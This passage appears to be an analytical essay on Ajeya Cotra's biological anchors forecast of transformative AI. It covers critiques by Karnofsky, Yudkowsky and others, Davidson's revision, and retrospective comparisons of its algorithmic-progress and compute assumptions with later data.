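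Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed and how the report's compute estimates relate to an overall forecast. On his reading, Cotra estimates when a crude method, training one enormous network by trial and error, becomes affordable, so AI would come sooner if engineers found a cleverer method. He titled a follow-up post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

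That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it is hard to reconcile with how Karnofsky used the result. His summary of the method lists several reasons its date could be too late. Engineers might program parts of the system by hand or find much more efficient ways of training it. Companies might combine many specialised systems, or earn enough from weaker AI to pay for larger training runs. He finds these more convincing than the reasons for a later date, and calls the evolution anchor very conservative. Yet he says his own best guesses were similar to the model's, because he prefers to err on the side of caution. If the model only gives a latest plausible date, its median shouldn't also be the best guess.

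Cotra also partly answers this in her report. Her requirements apply only to 2020 methods, and she expected the model to be too pessimistic about distant dates because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She also distinguished steady algorithmic progress from breakthroughs that make an impossible training problem feasible, like the one in Yudkowsky's Go example. But her main forecast gives such breakthroughs no effect, since it assumes that if none of the anchors is enough in 2020, transformative AI won't arrive before 2100.

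Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against treating any of the totals as a minimum. It is much weaker for estimating a date, because we can't predict when a search will become more efficient just from knowing that it can.

### What Davidson changed and what Crox found

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a new version of the model. He kept the central comparison between the effective compute a developer can get and the amount that training requires, but he let AI systems take over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so that progress speeds up as the systems get better. In Cotra's model, the three trends continue at rates set in advance, however capable AI becomes. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

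Two years later John Crox compared the model's inputs with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020, and Alexander's retrospective reports the results. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they roughly predicted the boom in data centres, but they ignored that companies were also making training runs longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a factor of 3.0.

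Physical training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and multiplying that by 3.0 gives the total yearly growth factor of 10.7. Cotra and Davidson predicted that effective compute would also grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the match is a coincidence. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concludes that underestimated algorithmic progress caused most of the error, and the growth rates support this. The true total growth rate was 3.0 times the predicted one. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 and physical compute for a factor of 1.3, so on a logarithmic scale about three quarters of the shortfall came from algorithms.

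Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to two or three years, partly because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a transformative task. If she had kept the 16-month figure, her yearly factor would have been about 1.7, which would have closed only about 30% of the gap to 3.0. Alexander blames the rest on the choice of task. The measured rate varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

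Epoch AI's 3.0 is less certain than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that nearly agree, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first is for the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The second is Dario Amodei's guess of about a factor of 4 a year. The third comes from a study of prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware and for competition, and prices reflect the cost of running a model. An improvement can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if all three estimates measured the same quantity.

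Several readers noticed early that the forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms were weak. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* contrasts her distribution for the training requirement, which covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, with her guesses for these three inputs, on which she had spent relatively little time. nostalgebraist complained that the algorithmic forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers. Hobbhahn called the model overconfident because it used single values for price and algorithmic trends instead of distributions. A wider range of growth rates would have put more probability on early dates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

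Nobody has trained a transformative model yet, so Alexander can only judge Cotra's 2052 date against what forecasters now believe. The data since 2020 test her growth rates, but they can't yet show that an anchor was right. They show only that developers have passed some of the lower compute totals without producing a transformative model.

### Whether the extreme anchors cancel

Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. He says the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates.

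This is because Cotra gave 35% to anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon one, 30% to that anchor itself, and 35% to anchors that require more or to the possibility that none is enough. With equal weight on either side, the median of the mixture has to be close to the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, though not exactly there because the distributions overlap. Replacing the evolution anchor with any other very large number, or the lifetime anchor with any other small one, would change the median little. This robustness is not evidence that the medium-horizon anchor is correct. A forecaster who gave 70% to the three anchors with the lowest compute requirements would get a lower median from the same biological estimates.

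The cancellation also applies only to the median, while anyone planning for the next five years cares about the probability of a very early date. Most of that probability comes from the anchors that require the least training compute. Most of the probability of no transformative AI this century comes from the extra 10% and the anchors that require the most.

In the table above, the choice of horizon length matters about as much as the choice of growth rate. The short and long medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, which amounts to 13 years at the slower growth rate and 7 at the faster one. Correcting the growth rate moves the date for the medium-horizon anchor by 9 years. Alexander also says that the differences between horizon lengths matter little compared with algorithmic progress, but they seem unimportant only because Cotra put most of her weight near the middle.

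In arguing for a horizon of hours to days, he also confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length. He takes METR's measurements of the tasks that AI systems can complete as ruling out the anchor based on seconds. If anything, the measurements support that anchor, since the models learned mostly from short signals.

One critic of Alexander's post compares the cancelling anchors to an economist's forecast for next year's growth that looks sensible in the middle, but whose low end assumes the second coming of Christ and whose high end assumes an alien visit. Even if the two scenarios offset each other perfectly, the government should doubt the rest of the forecast, because the same economist produced it. The comparison is unfair to the lifetime anchor, which starts from a real case of learning. It is a stronger objection to the evolution anchor, because a count of nematodes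 has little to do with how engineers design networks.

The critic also argues that methods have changed since 2020. Alexander acknowledges that progress sped up around 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering, but thinks the effect was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. The critic replies that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more than the last. Much of the improvement therefore came from extra computation while the model runs, which Cotra's comparison of training totals leaves out. If so, Yudkowsky was partly right about the mechanism as well as the direction. It is hard to say how much this extra computation contributed, because its effects are difficult to separate from those of training.

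In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander described a different weakness, found by the commenter David Schneider-Joseph, and asked whether everyone had missed it. Cotra's requirements are supposed to describe 2020 methods. To judge how far those methods fell short of the brain, she compared human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and looked at the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. Schneider-Joseph quotes the result as about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. For the compute needed to run a model, she settled on one order of magnitude. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

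If he is right, there is no reason to start counting algorithmic progress from 2020. Twenty years of progress reduces the requirement by a factor of about 190 at Cotra's 30% a year, and by a factor of 3.5 billion at 3.0 times a year, so correcting the growth rate makes the starting year matter even more. Alexander's conclusion that the anchors were fine and the algorithmic forecast was wrong is also weaker, because nobody can check the size of a requirement "with 2020 methods" separately from the speed at which methods improve until somebody trains the system.

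Forecasters can use Cotra's method of converting a training requirement into dates without her biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as she did, but uses scaling laws for language models to bound the training requirement. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Those settings extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff. The median is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, but the change of bridge explains only part of the difference because the model also uses newer data for its other inputs.

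*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, finds that forecasts based on compute now centre on the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test how sensitive the influential models are to their assumptions, and they recommend tracking the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Several forecasts made in 2026 start from such measurements and don't use a brain estimate.
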